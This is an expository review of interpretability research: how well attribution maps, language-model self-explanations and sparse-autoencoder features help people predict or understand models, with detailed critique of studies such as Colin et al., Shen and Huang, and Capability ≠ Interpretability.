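An unfaithful explanation in words is much harder to notice than a strange heat map. Anyone who expects a classifier to recognise cows can see that something is wrong when the heat map highlights the meadow. But if a model's explanation describes reaching 95 by carrying, it looks right because the reader would have done the same, and checking every step only confirms the answer. People usually judge an explanation by whether it is clear, relevant and logically sound, and a model trained on human writing can produce explanations that meet all these standards without describing its own computation. Readers also tend to fill gaps with their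 own reasoning, and they have little reason to stop when the text sounds human.

### Does the stated reason predict the next answer?

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a test of explanations called *counterfactual simulatability*. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the person skips that question.

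Suppose a model calls the review "The film is slow but the ending is wonderful" positive, and explains that a good ending outweighs a slow pace. A reader would expect it to call "The film drags but the last scene is superb" positive too, but could not use the explanation to predict its response to "The costumes are cheap". The *precision* of the explanation is the share of predictions that turn out to be correct:

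precision = correct predictions / all predictions the explanation allows

If the reader can make predictions for eight of ten new reviews and six of those predictions are correct, precision is 0.75. The second measure, *generality*, reflects how varied those eight reviews are. An explanation that allowed predictions only about slow films with wonderful endings might be very precise but would reveal little about the model.

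The paper found that models' explanations had low precision, and that their precision did not correlate with how plausible people found them. So a developer who trains a model to give explanations people like cannot assume those explanations will also help people predict the model's behavior.

High precision alone doesn't show that an explanation helped, because readers might have predicted the answers without it. Most people would guess, for example, that a model will call a review full of praise positive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people, and language models acting as judges, make predictions before and after seeing an explanation. The improvement between the two rounds measures how much the explanation helped.

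The choice of new questions is just as important. Someone who believed Claude's account of carrying would correctly predict that it answers 85 when asked to add 47 and 38, but so would someone who knew about the two parallel routes. Adding two ten-digit numbers without written working would be a better test, because carrying produces every digit of the sum, while a rough estimate and a correct last digit would leave the middle digits undetermined.

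## Does a mismatch make explanations less useful?

Models often use different evidence than people do, group things differently and describe methods they did not use. These mismatches don't necessarily make explanations of the models less useful, as the grass classifier showed. An explanation is useful here if it helps a person with tasks such as predicting the model's next output, catching its mistakes or making a better decision.

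A mismatch may make explanations less useful for three reasons. Readers may judge an explanation against the one they would have given. They may also need some knowledge of the task to get much from an explanation. Finally, models may rely on patterns that people cannot perceive, and no faithful explanation could make those patterns look sensible.

### Readers compare the explanation with their own

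Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that before seeing an explanation, people expect a model to decide as they would, just as they tend to assume that a stranger they know little about thinks as they do. In their theory, people who see an attribution map compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose map it most resembles.

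The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(c | e, x) = P(c | x) · p(e | c, x) / sum of P(c′ | x) · p(e | c′, x) over all the possible labels c′

Here x is the picture, e is the map and c is a label the model might have given. P(c | x) is how likely the reader thought that label was before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), is how well the map fits the label in the reader's eyes:

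p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The similarity is the cosine between the model's map and the average of the maps people draw for the label. The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the two maps diverge.

Suppose the grass classifier labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow", and its map highlights the meadow. A reader who hasn't seen the label has to guess whether it was "cow" or "hay", and starts out 90 per cent sure of "cow". The map's similarity to the one she would draw is 0.2 for a cow and 0.8 for hay. If λ is 3, the map fits "hay" about six times as well, and her confidence in "cow" falls to 60 per cent. The map is faithful, but it has made her prediction worse. The same map would have helped her if the classifier had mistaken the picture for hay.

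Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which the network ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the network had given. One label was always correct, and if the network had made a mistake, the other was its answer. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw attribution maps. Separate groups outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. These outlines served as the maps that participants would have drawn themselves.

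When people predicted the network's label without attribution maps, they chose the correct label for the photograph 73 per cent of the time, although the network had been right on only a third of the photographs. They evidently expected it to label the photographs as they would. The maps raised the accuracy of their predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the network was right. Accuracy rose by 8 points on average but fell on 33 of the 89 photographs.

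Across the photographs, the theory's forecasts of people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual accuracy. Some of this correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group that saw no maps. But a version of the theory that ignored the maps did significantly worse, so including the comparison with one's own explanation improves the forecasts.

This is good evidence that readers start from their own way of deciding, but weaker evidence that a mismatch makes explanations less useful. The maps helped most when the network did something people had not expected, and did harm when it was right for reasons people would not have given. The network got two-thirds of the photographs wrong, which favoured the maps. If the maps helped and harmed by the same amounts with a network that was right 80 per cent of the time, the average gain would shrink to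 less than half a percentage point.

The formula also treats every picture as if it were the reader's first. It predicts that someone who had seen the meadow highlighted in fifty pictures would still take it as a sign of hay in the next one. Real readers can learn, and they may not all reason in the same way. *CoAX* (2026) infers several different strategies from people's answers about a model that works with income data. Its simulated participants closely matched real ones in how common each strategy was and how often it led to a correct answer, though the researchers had fitted the simulation to human data.

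### What the reader knows about the task

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things a person might learn from an explanation: what the model will answer, what the right answer is, and whether the model is wrong. They then consider which of these a person could learn without *intuitions*, their term for knowledge or hunches about the task itself.

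Their example is an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort articles by topic with a model's help. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model has filed under sports. The alien can learn that this string of characters goes with that output and use it to predict the model's answer for the next article, but cannot tell whether an article about basketball belongs under sports.

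The paper proves that an explanation can improve someone's predictions of the model even if they have no intuitions about the task. It also proves that if the person already sees the model's answer, the explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the right answer or of the model's mistakes unless they have some intuitions about the task. This is because the explanation comes entirely from the model, so it adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the input and the model. The paper's introduction overstates these results when it claims that effective explanations are impossible without human intuitions, since the first result shows that explanations can still help people predict the model.

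Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from those two things. Real people gain only if the explanation helps them use information they would otherwise have missed. For a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, they estimated that ideal use of the patient's data could improve the expected result by about 25 per cent over ignoring it. The explanations alone contained much less of this information, and attribution methods provided less of it than examples of similar patients did. They also cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

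To see how intuitions affect responses, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed only age and education, and came with a prediction and an explanation that highlighted either age or education. The researchers invented the predictions and explanations to control whether they agreed with the common intuitions that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more.

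The results below are for the 70 people who held these intuitions. They are described for a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, but each figure also includes the opposite case, a person in their late forties who left education after middle school.

| Predicted income | Factor highlighted | How often people agreed with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.7% |
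| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.6% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.0% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.1% |

The top two rows share a prediction and so do the bottom two, so the difference within each pair reflects the explanation. When the prediction was a high income, people agreed 7 percentage points less often if the explanation was that the person was young, which is an odd reason to predict a high income. When the prediction was a low income, the highlighted factor changed agreement by only 3 points. Changing the prediction itself changed agreement by about 60 to 70 points, so these people were judging mainly whether the prediction seemed right.

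Another group saw the same profiles with age and education renamed "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the predictions 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for everyone who saw the real names. This fits the idea that people follow the model when they have no intuitions about the features. But half the predictions contradicted common sense by design, so people who knew what the features were had good reason to disagree more often. The experiment measured agreement rather than understanding, and agreeing with a prediction because its explanation sounds familiar can be a mistake.

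The argument shows that people need to know the task, but not that the model must resemble them. To catch errors, they must notice when the evidence the model uses differs from what they think it should use. Someone who knows that race should play no part in predicting reoffending can object when an explanation highlights it.

Readers' own knowledge can also mislead them when they judge an explanation. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was informative because the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invented a stay there were less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would still dismiss it as an accident. When a highlighted word makes no sense to readers, the model may be at fault or the readers may be missing a fact, and they can't tell which from the highlighting alone.

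### Patterns that people cannot perceive

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a model give a different answer. Fel takes such examples as a strong sign that networks and people do not work in quite the same way. They also suggest a more basic obstacle to explanation, because if a model's decisions depend on patterns that no one can see, a faithful map of those patterns will look like noise, and any map that looks sensible will have to leave them out.

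This argument holds only if the patterns are both imperceptible and predictive. An adversarial example by itself shows only that a model responds to something people cannot see. That response could be an accident of training that contributes nothing to the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, in which case an explanation of an ordinary decision could safely omit it. Likewise, the experiments with metamers and blurred images show that networks respond to details people ignore, but not how often those details lead to a correct answer.

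A pattern that people cannot perceive is also different from one they have never noticed. Most people can't say what distinguishes the leaves of two related plants, but they can see the veins once someone points to them. Even a pattern that people cannot perceive can sometimes be made visible, as when an infrared camera turns heat into colours. An explanation could do something similar by enlarging or exaggerating the pattern. The reader would then see what the model responds to, although they might have no name for it. So a heat map isn't useful when the pattern is imperceptible, but another kind of explanation could be.

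### Learning to predict a model

All three arguments lead to predictions about what people can learn from explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online, 723 of whom passed the study's checks, and tested whether people who had studied explanations of some of a model's decisions could predict its decisions on new pictures.

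In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. While studying, some participants saw only the pictures and answers, and others also saw attribution maps from one of six methods. Nobody saw a map during the test, because a map can give away the answer without teaching anything about how the model works. Participants could look back at the pictures they had studied, so the test did not depend on memory.

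Another group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions and were unrelated to the model. This tested whether any map would help, perhaps by making people look harder.

The measure of success, which Colin and colleagues call *Utility*, compares people who studied explanations with people who did not:

Utility-K = share of the model's answers predicted correctly after studying K pictures with explanations / share predicted correctly after studying the same pictures without them

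A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did better without them. The overall Utility combines the three rounds. Colin and colleagues describe it as an area under a curve, but their published figures match the plain average.

One of the three tests used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. The researchers deliberately trained it on biased pictures, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. Half the pictures in the experiment were ones it got wrong, so people who used their own knowledge of dogs and wolves would do no better than chance. Grad-CAM, the method that produces smooth, broad maps, gave the best explanations.

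| Round | Correct predictions with Grad-CAM | Correct predictions without explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average of the three ratios is 1.34. After studying only 15 pictures, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about five in six of the model's answers, while people who had not seen the maps correctly predicted less than two-thirds.

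The second test used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The model relied on clues that experts use, such as leaf veins and edges. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Half of its answers were again wrong.

| Source of the maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
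| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves but had the lowest score for foxes.

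The husky result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that a mismatch makes explanations less useful. The model relied on the snowy background, where a person would look at the animal, yet explanations helped more in this test than in either of the others. Participants could recognise the snow and had a word for it, so after seeing the background highlighted a few times, they could work out the rule and apply it to new pictures.

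The leaf result similarly weakens the third argument. Participants had no training in botany but still learned something from maps that pointed to features they would probably have overlooked. The gains look smaller than for huskies partly because people could predict about three-quarters of the model's answers on leaves without any help, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only about 1.33.

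That ceiling makes this measure awkward for testing alignment. Suppose a model reasons so much like a person that people can predict 95 per cent of its answers without help. The best possible Utility is then 1.05, so its explanations will seem almost useless, although people understand the model very well. The husky classifier could reach a high Utility because people started out with the wrong idea about it, and a mismatch leaves more for explanations to correct. To find out whether people understand aligned models better, researchers would also need to compare how well people predict each model with whatever explanations they have.

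### Where the model looks and what it finds there

Colin and colleagues considered several reasons why maps failed for the foxes. Faithfulness scores from an erasure test did not explain the failure, although unfaithful maps were the obvious explanation. In the two tests where maps did help, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure, and overall, faithfulness was weakly and possibly negatively related to Utility.

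Faithfulness still seems to matter, since participants who studied maps unrelated to the model did slightly worse on two of the three tests than those who saw no maps. The erasure test also tends to favour methods that erase things in the same way as the test does. Even so, choosing the method that scores best on this standard test is evidently a poor way to find explanations that people can use.

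Maps can also be too complicated to read. The researchers estimated each map's complexity by how much a standard image format could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but leaves showed no clear pattern, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

They favour the explanation that an attribution map shows which part of an image a model relies on, but not which feature of that part matters. For huskies and wolves, the location was nearly enough, because highlighted snow looks nothing like highlighted grass. For the foxes, a map might highlight the ears of both species without showing whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour, so people would know where to look but have no rule to apply.

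To check this, the researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two categories using an automatic measure of visual similarity that approximates human judgments. The more alike the regions were, the less useful the maps tended to be. For the foxes, the regions were very alike whichever method produced the maps. This supports the explanation, but there were only three tests, and they also differed in the networks, the categories and how well people did without help, any of which could have contributed to the result.

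The rival hypothesis in Fel's thesis, that the model's strategies are too far from human reasoning, calls for changing the model rather than the explanation. He points out that many models can have the same accuracy. Researchers call such a collection a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event:

Rashomon set = {f : P(f(x) = y) = κ}

Here f is a model, x is an input, y is the correct answer and κ is the accuracy that all models in the set share. Some of these models may use strategies closer to people's, or may be easier for people to predict. If so, developers could choose a more understandable model without losing accuracy.

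However, being human-like and being easy to predict are different properties. The husky classifier is very unlike a person, but a few explanations make it very easy to predict. A model could also use similar evidence to people but combine it in a way that makes its mistakes hard to foresee.

The experiment cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right, because it never compared a more human-like model with a less human-like one on the same pictures. Everyone in the fox test tried to predict the same network. Comparing the three tests counts against the simple form of the alignment hypothesis, since explanations helped people most with the model that relied on the background. The hypothesis can still hold if explanations depend on people having a concept for the evidence, whether or not they would have used that evidence themselves. People have a concept of snow, but they may not have one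 for whatever the network used to tell the foxes apart. This version of the hypothesis is close to the other one, because an explanation that showed people what the network was using in the ears might give them the concept they lacked. Fel attempts this with concept-based explanations.

### When explanations make predictions worse

The failure on foxes had a precedent in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), which found that attribution maps could make people worse at guessing a model's mistakes. Shen and Huang told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. Some workers also saw five attribution maps of the photograph.

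In a first experiment, workers who saw the maps guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for those who did not. The two groups saw different photographs, and most workers were in both groups. In a second experiment, both groups saw the same 200 photographs and no worker could be in both. The result was similar, with 63 per cent correct with maps and 73 per cent without. The "roughly 10%" in the paper's summary is therefore a drop of 8 to 10 percentage points.

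Shen and Huang also sorted the mistakes by their probable cause. The figures below come from the second experiment and leave out six photographs whose official labels were probably wrong.

| Probable cause of the model's mistake | Photographs | Correct guesses without maps | Correct guesses with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two things look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The model relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
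| The model chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The model used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |

Only the two declines were statistically significant. The first counts against the idea that mismatch is to blame, because people often confuse things that look alike too. They guessed most of these mistakes without help, presumably by considering what else the object might be. The maps were most harmful where people's own way of seeing was already a good guide to the model's, perhaps because the maps drew attention away from how alike the two things looked. The random wrong options probably made these mistakes easier to guess, since few of those options would have looked like the object.

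The second decline seems to contradict the husky result, because the model relied on the background in both cases. In one of Shen and Huang's examples, a classifier labeled a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain", although the picture had no curtain in it. The results may differ because of what people had a chance to learn. The husky participants studied 15 decisions about the same two animals and could discover a rule. Shen and Huang's workers saw mistakes from a classifier with a thousand possible labels and had to interpret each set of maps on its own, which is the situation that Yang and colleagues' theory describes. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because this category had only 18 photographs.

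If readers always compared a model's attribution maps with their own idea of what matters, they should trust the model less when its maps highlight irrelevant things. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Most groups also saw a model's guess, and some saw an attribution map with it. The guesses always came from the same model, but there were three kinds of map. Some showed what that model had used, mostly the eyes and the lines on the face. Others came from a second model, trained on pictures in which background brightness revealed the person's age, and these often highlighted the background as well as the face. The rest were random blobs away from the face.

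| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a map from the same model | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from the model that used backgrounds | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's guess helped, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The misleading maps also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in the model, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. One participant described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Even so, people who saw random maps gave them an average of 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.4 for genuine maps.

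These people apparently saw the mismatch and did little about it. That need not contradict Yang and colleagues, whose participants had to predict the model's answer from the map alone. Chu and colleagues gave participants the answer, so participants could ignore the map and judge whether the age looked right, much as people in the income experiment seem to have judged the predictions. An explanation that conflicts with people's expectations can help or harm them only if they use it. Chu and colleagues also changed the maps while keeping the model the same, so their trial shows how people respond to a strange explanation, not whether a strange model is harder to understand.

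### Changing the fit between people and models

More recent studies examine the fit between people and explanations more directly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* analyzes the reasons people gave for their predictions about language models. An explanation could help when it stated a rule that the model then applied to the next question. It could distract people when it was persuasive but had little to do with how the model would answer. When a new question changed an important condition that the explanation had not covered, people often said they were unsure what the model would do.

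These cases are individual examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that an explanation is useful for prediction when the reader understands the rule it describes and the model follows that rule. Readers can easily accept an explanation in familiar terms even if the model doesn't follow it. A model that reasons like a person might make both conditions more likely, but a simple rule that no person would use could work just as well, as with the husky classifier.

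In *Editable XAI* (2026), some people could edit a model's explanations while others could only read them. Those who could edit understood the model better, and their understanding improved more once explanations were available. The editable explanations also ended up closer to a set of guideline rules than the read-only ones. This study comes closer to varying the mismatch itself, because editing can make an explanation match rules that a person already accepts.

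This result still does not show that the better fit caused the better understanding. People who edit an explanation have to think about what each part does, and they might learn more from that effort even if the result were no closer to their own reasoning. The number of times people revised an explanation did affect how closely the model's predictions matched the guidelines. To separate the two effects, a study could give a third group the explanations that others had edited, without letting this group change them. If this group understood the model as well as the editors did, the fit would explain more of the improvement than the effort.

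## Are the internal features of human-like models easier to understand?

If Fel's first hypothesis is right, people will understand a more human-like model better even when the kind of explanation stays the same. Researchers have begun to test this on features, the parts of a model's internal activity that respond to particular properties of the input. They show people examples of what activates a feature, check whether people understand the feature, and compare the results across models. Understanding features is a more modest goal than predicting a model's decisions, because someone could know exactly what a feature responds to without knowing how the model uses it.

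### How sparse autoencoders find features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as cows' ears and car tyres, so units can be hard to interpret as features, even though they are the obvious candidates. The usual explanation is that a network encodes more properties than it has units, so it spreads each property over many units that also help encode other properties.

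A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to separate these properties. Its encoder turns a representation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list:

z = σ(A(e − b) + c)

ê = Dz + b

Here e is the original representation, z is the long list and ê is the reconstruction. σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero. Training adjusts A, D, b and c. Each column of D is a fixed pattern of activity, which researchers treat as a feature, and the matching number in z gives how strongly that feature is present.

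For most of the models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the autoencoder turned the 768 numbers that encode each patch of a picture into 7,680, of which at most 38 could be nonzero. This tight limit is meant to produce separate patterns for grass and horns, for example, rather than patterns that mix the two.

This training does not reward features for being recognisable to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a dictionary of features can be sparse and rebuild a model's activity accurately without matching human concepts. Researchers therefore have to test whether people recognise the features.

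### Choosing the picture that activates a feature

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest early test, which used single units from nine models. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. The experiment collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

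When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did no better with any of the newer models than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. They also did no better with models that made more human-like decisions, which seemed to be evidence against the alignment hypothesis.

The 80 per cent accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures, accuracy fell sharply.

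*Capability ≠ Interpretability* identifies answering by elimination as a further problem. If the pictures that barely activate a unit include corn, and one of the new pictures shows corn, a participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to. To see how much this mattered, the experimenters replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little about it. Participants still scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing for both models tested.

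| Network | Correct in the original study | Correct with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer in the original study, but the transformer is ahead when each score is compared with its own baseline. If the scores are instead corrected with the same formula as kappa, both networks get 0.57. Either way, the original scores cannot be used to rank these two models, and the finding that human-likeness made no difference is based on the same kind of score.

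### Clicking where a feature will respond

In the workshop paper *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to point to the feature, so that they could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature responds. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to respond.

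The new photographs came from 559 broad ImageNet categories, one from each. For each photograph, the researchers tested the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the model. People therefore had to find features in ordinary pictures where the model was using them, rather than in the most extreme pictures.

The researchers scored each click against a heat map of the new photograph. They made these maps with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the response changes. The score uses two percentiles. The first, p, is the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, and the second, m, is the share whose value is no higher than the map's average.

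If p is below m: score = 0.5 × p / m

Otherwise: score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If the average activation in a picture is at percentile 0.70, a click at percentile 0.94 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30, or 0.9, and a click at percentile 0.35 scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the person clicked on a spot with average activation. The researchers call this chance level, although random clicks on this picture would average 0.40.

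Colin and colleagues compared three models from one family: DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures; its successor, DINOv3; and a copy of DINOv2 trained further on NIGHTS, the collection of human judgments about fine visual similarity. The results come from 119 participants.

| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS | Median click score, out of 100 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84% |
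| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77% |

The fine-tuned model scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is the most direct evidence so far that making a model more human-like makes its features easier to understand, because the original and fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 began as the same network. The gain was large, but accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

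That loss suggests another explanation. Further training on any narrow task might simplify a network's features, and simpler features could be easier to find whether or not they are more human. A copy of DINOv2 trained on the same pictures with the human answers shuffled would have tested this, but the study had no such control. When Colin and colleagues looked at examples, the fine-tuned model's features seemed to cover smaller areas and be less visually rich than those of the other models, which fits either explanation.

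### Six models compared

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* used the same click test on six vision transformers, with 377 participants across all its tasks. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they were trained on labelled pictures. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large datasets.

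Some participants described features in words instead of clicking. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the parts of the photographs that activated the feature most, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Click score | Fit of description to pictures | Similarity between descriptions | Confidence |
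|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks and on both measures of descriptions. The differences in fit are larger than they look, because even a description paired with pictures of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19, which shortens the useful part of the scale.

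People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. A developer who only asked users whether a model's features made sense to them could therefore choose a model whose features they understand less well.

The gap between supervised and foundation models is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 fell from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The supervised models may also have benefited because the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures, which is close to what supervised models are trained to do. Foundation models may have clearer features that matter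 more for other tasks.

### What went with a higher score

The same paper examines which properties of the six models went with higher scores. One was *locality*, the extent to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the picture. The researchers measured it from the heat maps:

locality = (√n − sum of the values / √(sum of the squared values)) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels. In a four-pixel map, the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give a locality of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 give 0, and 1, 1, 0, 0 give about 0.59. The formula does not account for whether the active pixels are next to each other. A second measure, which reflects whether they form groups, showed the same trend, but only its correlation with the similarity between descriptions was significant.

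The other properties included accuracy and several kinds of agreement with people. The table gives their correlations with the three measures of understanding.

| Property of the model | Click score | Fit of description | Similarity between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
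| Fine similarity, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

Only the correlations for locality and THINGS were statistically significant. Taken at face value, they suggest that people understand features best when the features respond to a confined area and the model groups broad categories as people do. Whether the model relied on the same parts of a picture as people made no detectable difference, so this comparison does not support the evidence version of the alignment hypothesis.

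With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, so even a fairly strong relationship would usually go undetected. The researchers also tested 27 correlations, between nine properties and three measures. After a standard correction for that many tests, only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and the fit of descriptions would remain significant.

The paper calls these rank correlations, but a rank correlation across six models without ties cannot be 0.91, since the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94. The reported figures are probably ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can strongly affect.

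With so few models, other properties can correlate with the scores just as well. The autoencoders captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the two supervised models' activity, 73 per cent in CLIP's, 80 in DINOv2's, 82 in DINOv3's and 90 in SigLIP's. Models with less of their variation captured generally scored better on how well the descriptions fit. The two rankings are almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of about −0.94 between the percentages and the scores. People may have found the supervised models' features clearer partly because the autoencoders left out more of those models' complexity.

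The paper rejects reconstruction as an explanation because models with similar reconstruction, such as ViT-S and ViT-B, could have quite different click scores. This is a fair point about clicks, where the correlation is weaker (about −0.76), but it is less convincing for descriptions, where ViT-S and ViT-B had nearly the same score.

The result for THINGS also conflicts with earlier measurements. A correlation of 0.84 with click scores is possible only if DINOv2 agreed with people less than ViT-B did. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that DINOv2 agreed with people more than two transformers trained on ImageNet labels did. The studies may have used differently trained networks or calculated agreement differently. Until someone reconciles the findings, it is uncertain which models group broad categories most like people do, and so whether those models have clearer features.

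### Why might training on NIGHTS help if agreement with NIGHTS does not predict clarity?

The two studies' results on fine similarity seem to conflict. Training DINOv2 to match the NIGHTS judgments made its features much easier to locate, but among the six models, those that matched the judgments more closely had slightly lower scores. A difference in method is unlikely to be the cause, because the studies share three authors and the click test, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about the same in both.

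The results may not conflict. The correlation of −0.41 comes from six models, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.92 to 0.60, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The models may also have been too alike for any relationship to show. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were only one percentage point apart on NIGHTS, while fine-tuning raised DINOv2's score by almost nine points.

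An intervention usually gives better evidence about causes than a comparison between existing models. The six models differed in their training data, objectives and many other respects, any of which could have hidden an effect of alignment or looked like one. The fine-tuning experiment avoided most of these differences, but training on NIGHTS changes more about a model than its similarity to people.

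Locality could explain the results of both studies. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS seems to have made DINOv2's features more local, perhaps because people judging fine similarity attend to details and ignore much of the surroundings. If local features are easier to find, the fine-tuned model would score better even if its resemblance to people did not help in any other way. Locality would then predict the scores across the six models, while agreement with NIGHTS would not. DINOv3 fits this explanation because its training encourages local features without using human judgments. Its click scores were higher than DINOv2's in both studies, though not significantly so in the first.

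Alternatively, training on fine similarity may also have improved how DINOv2 groups broad categories. Among the six models, agreement with people on these categories went with clearer features. Colin and colleagues measured the fine-tuned model's agreement only with NIGHTS, so their results cannot show whether its grouping of broad categories improved.

The click test may itself favour local features. Suppose a person perfectly understands two features, one that responds to a cow's eye and one that responds about equally to a whole meadow. For the eye, she clicks on the centre, where the heat map peaks, and scores close to 1. For the meadow, she could reasonably click anywhere on the grass. Her score would average only about 0.75, because small differences in the map decide how that spot ranks against the rest of the meadow.

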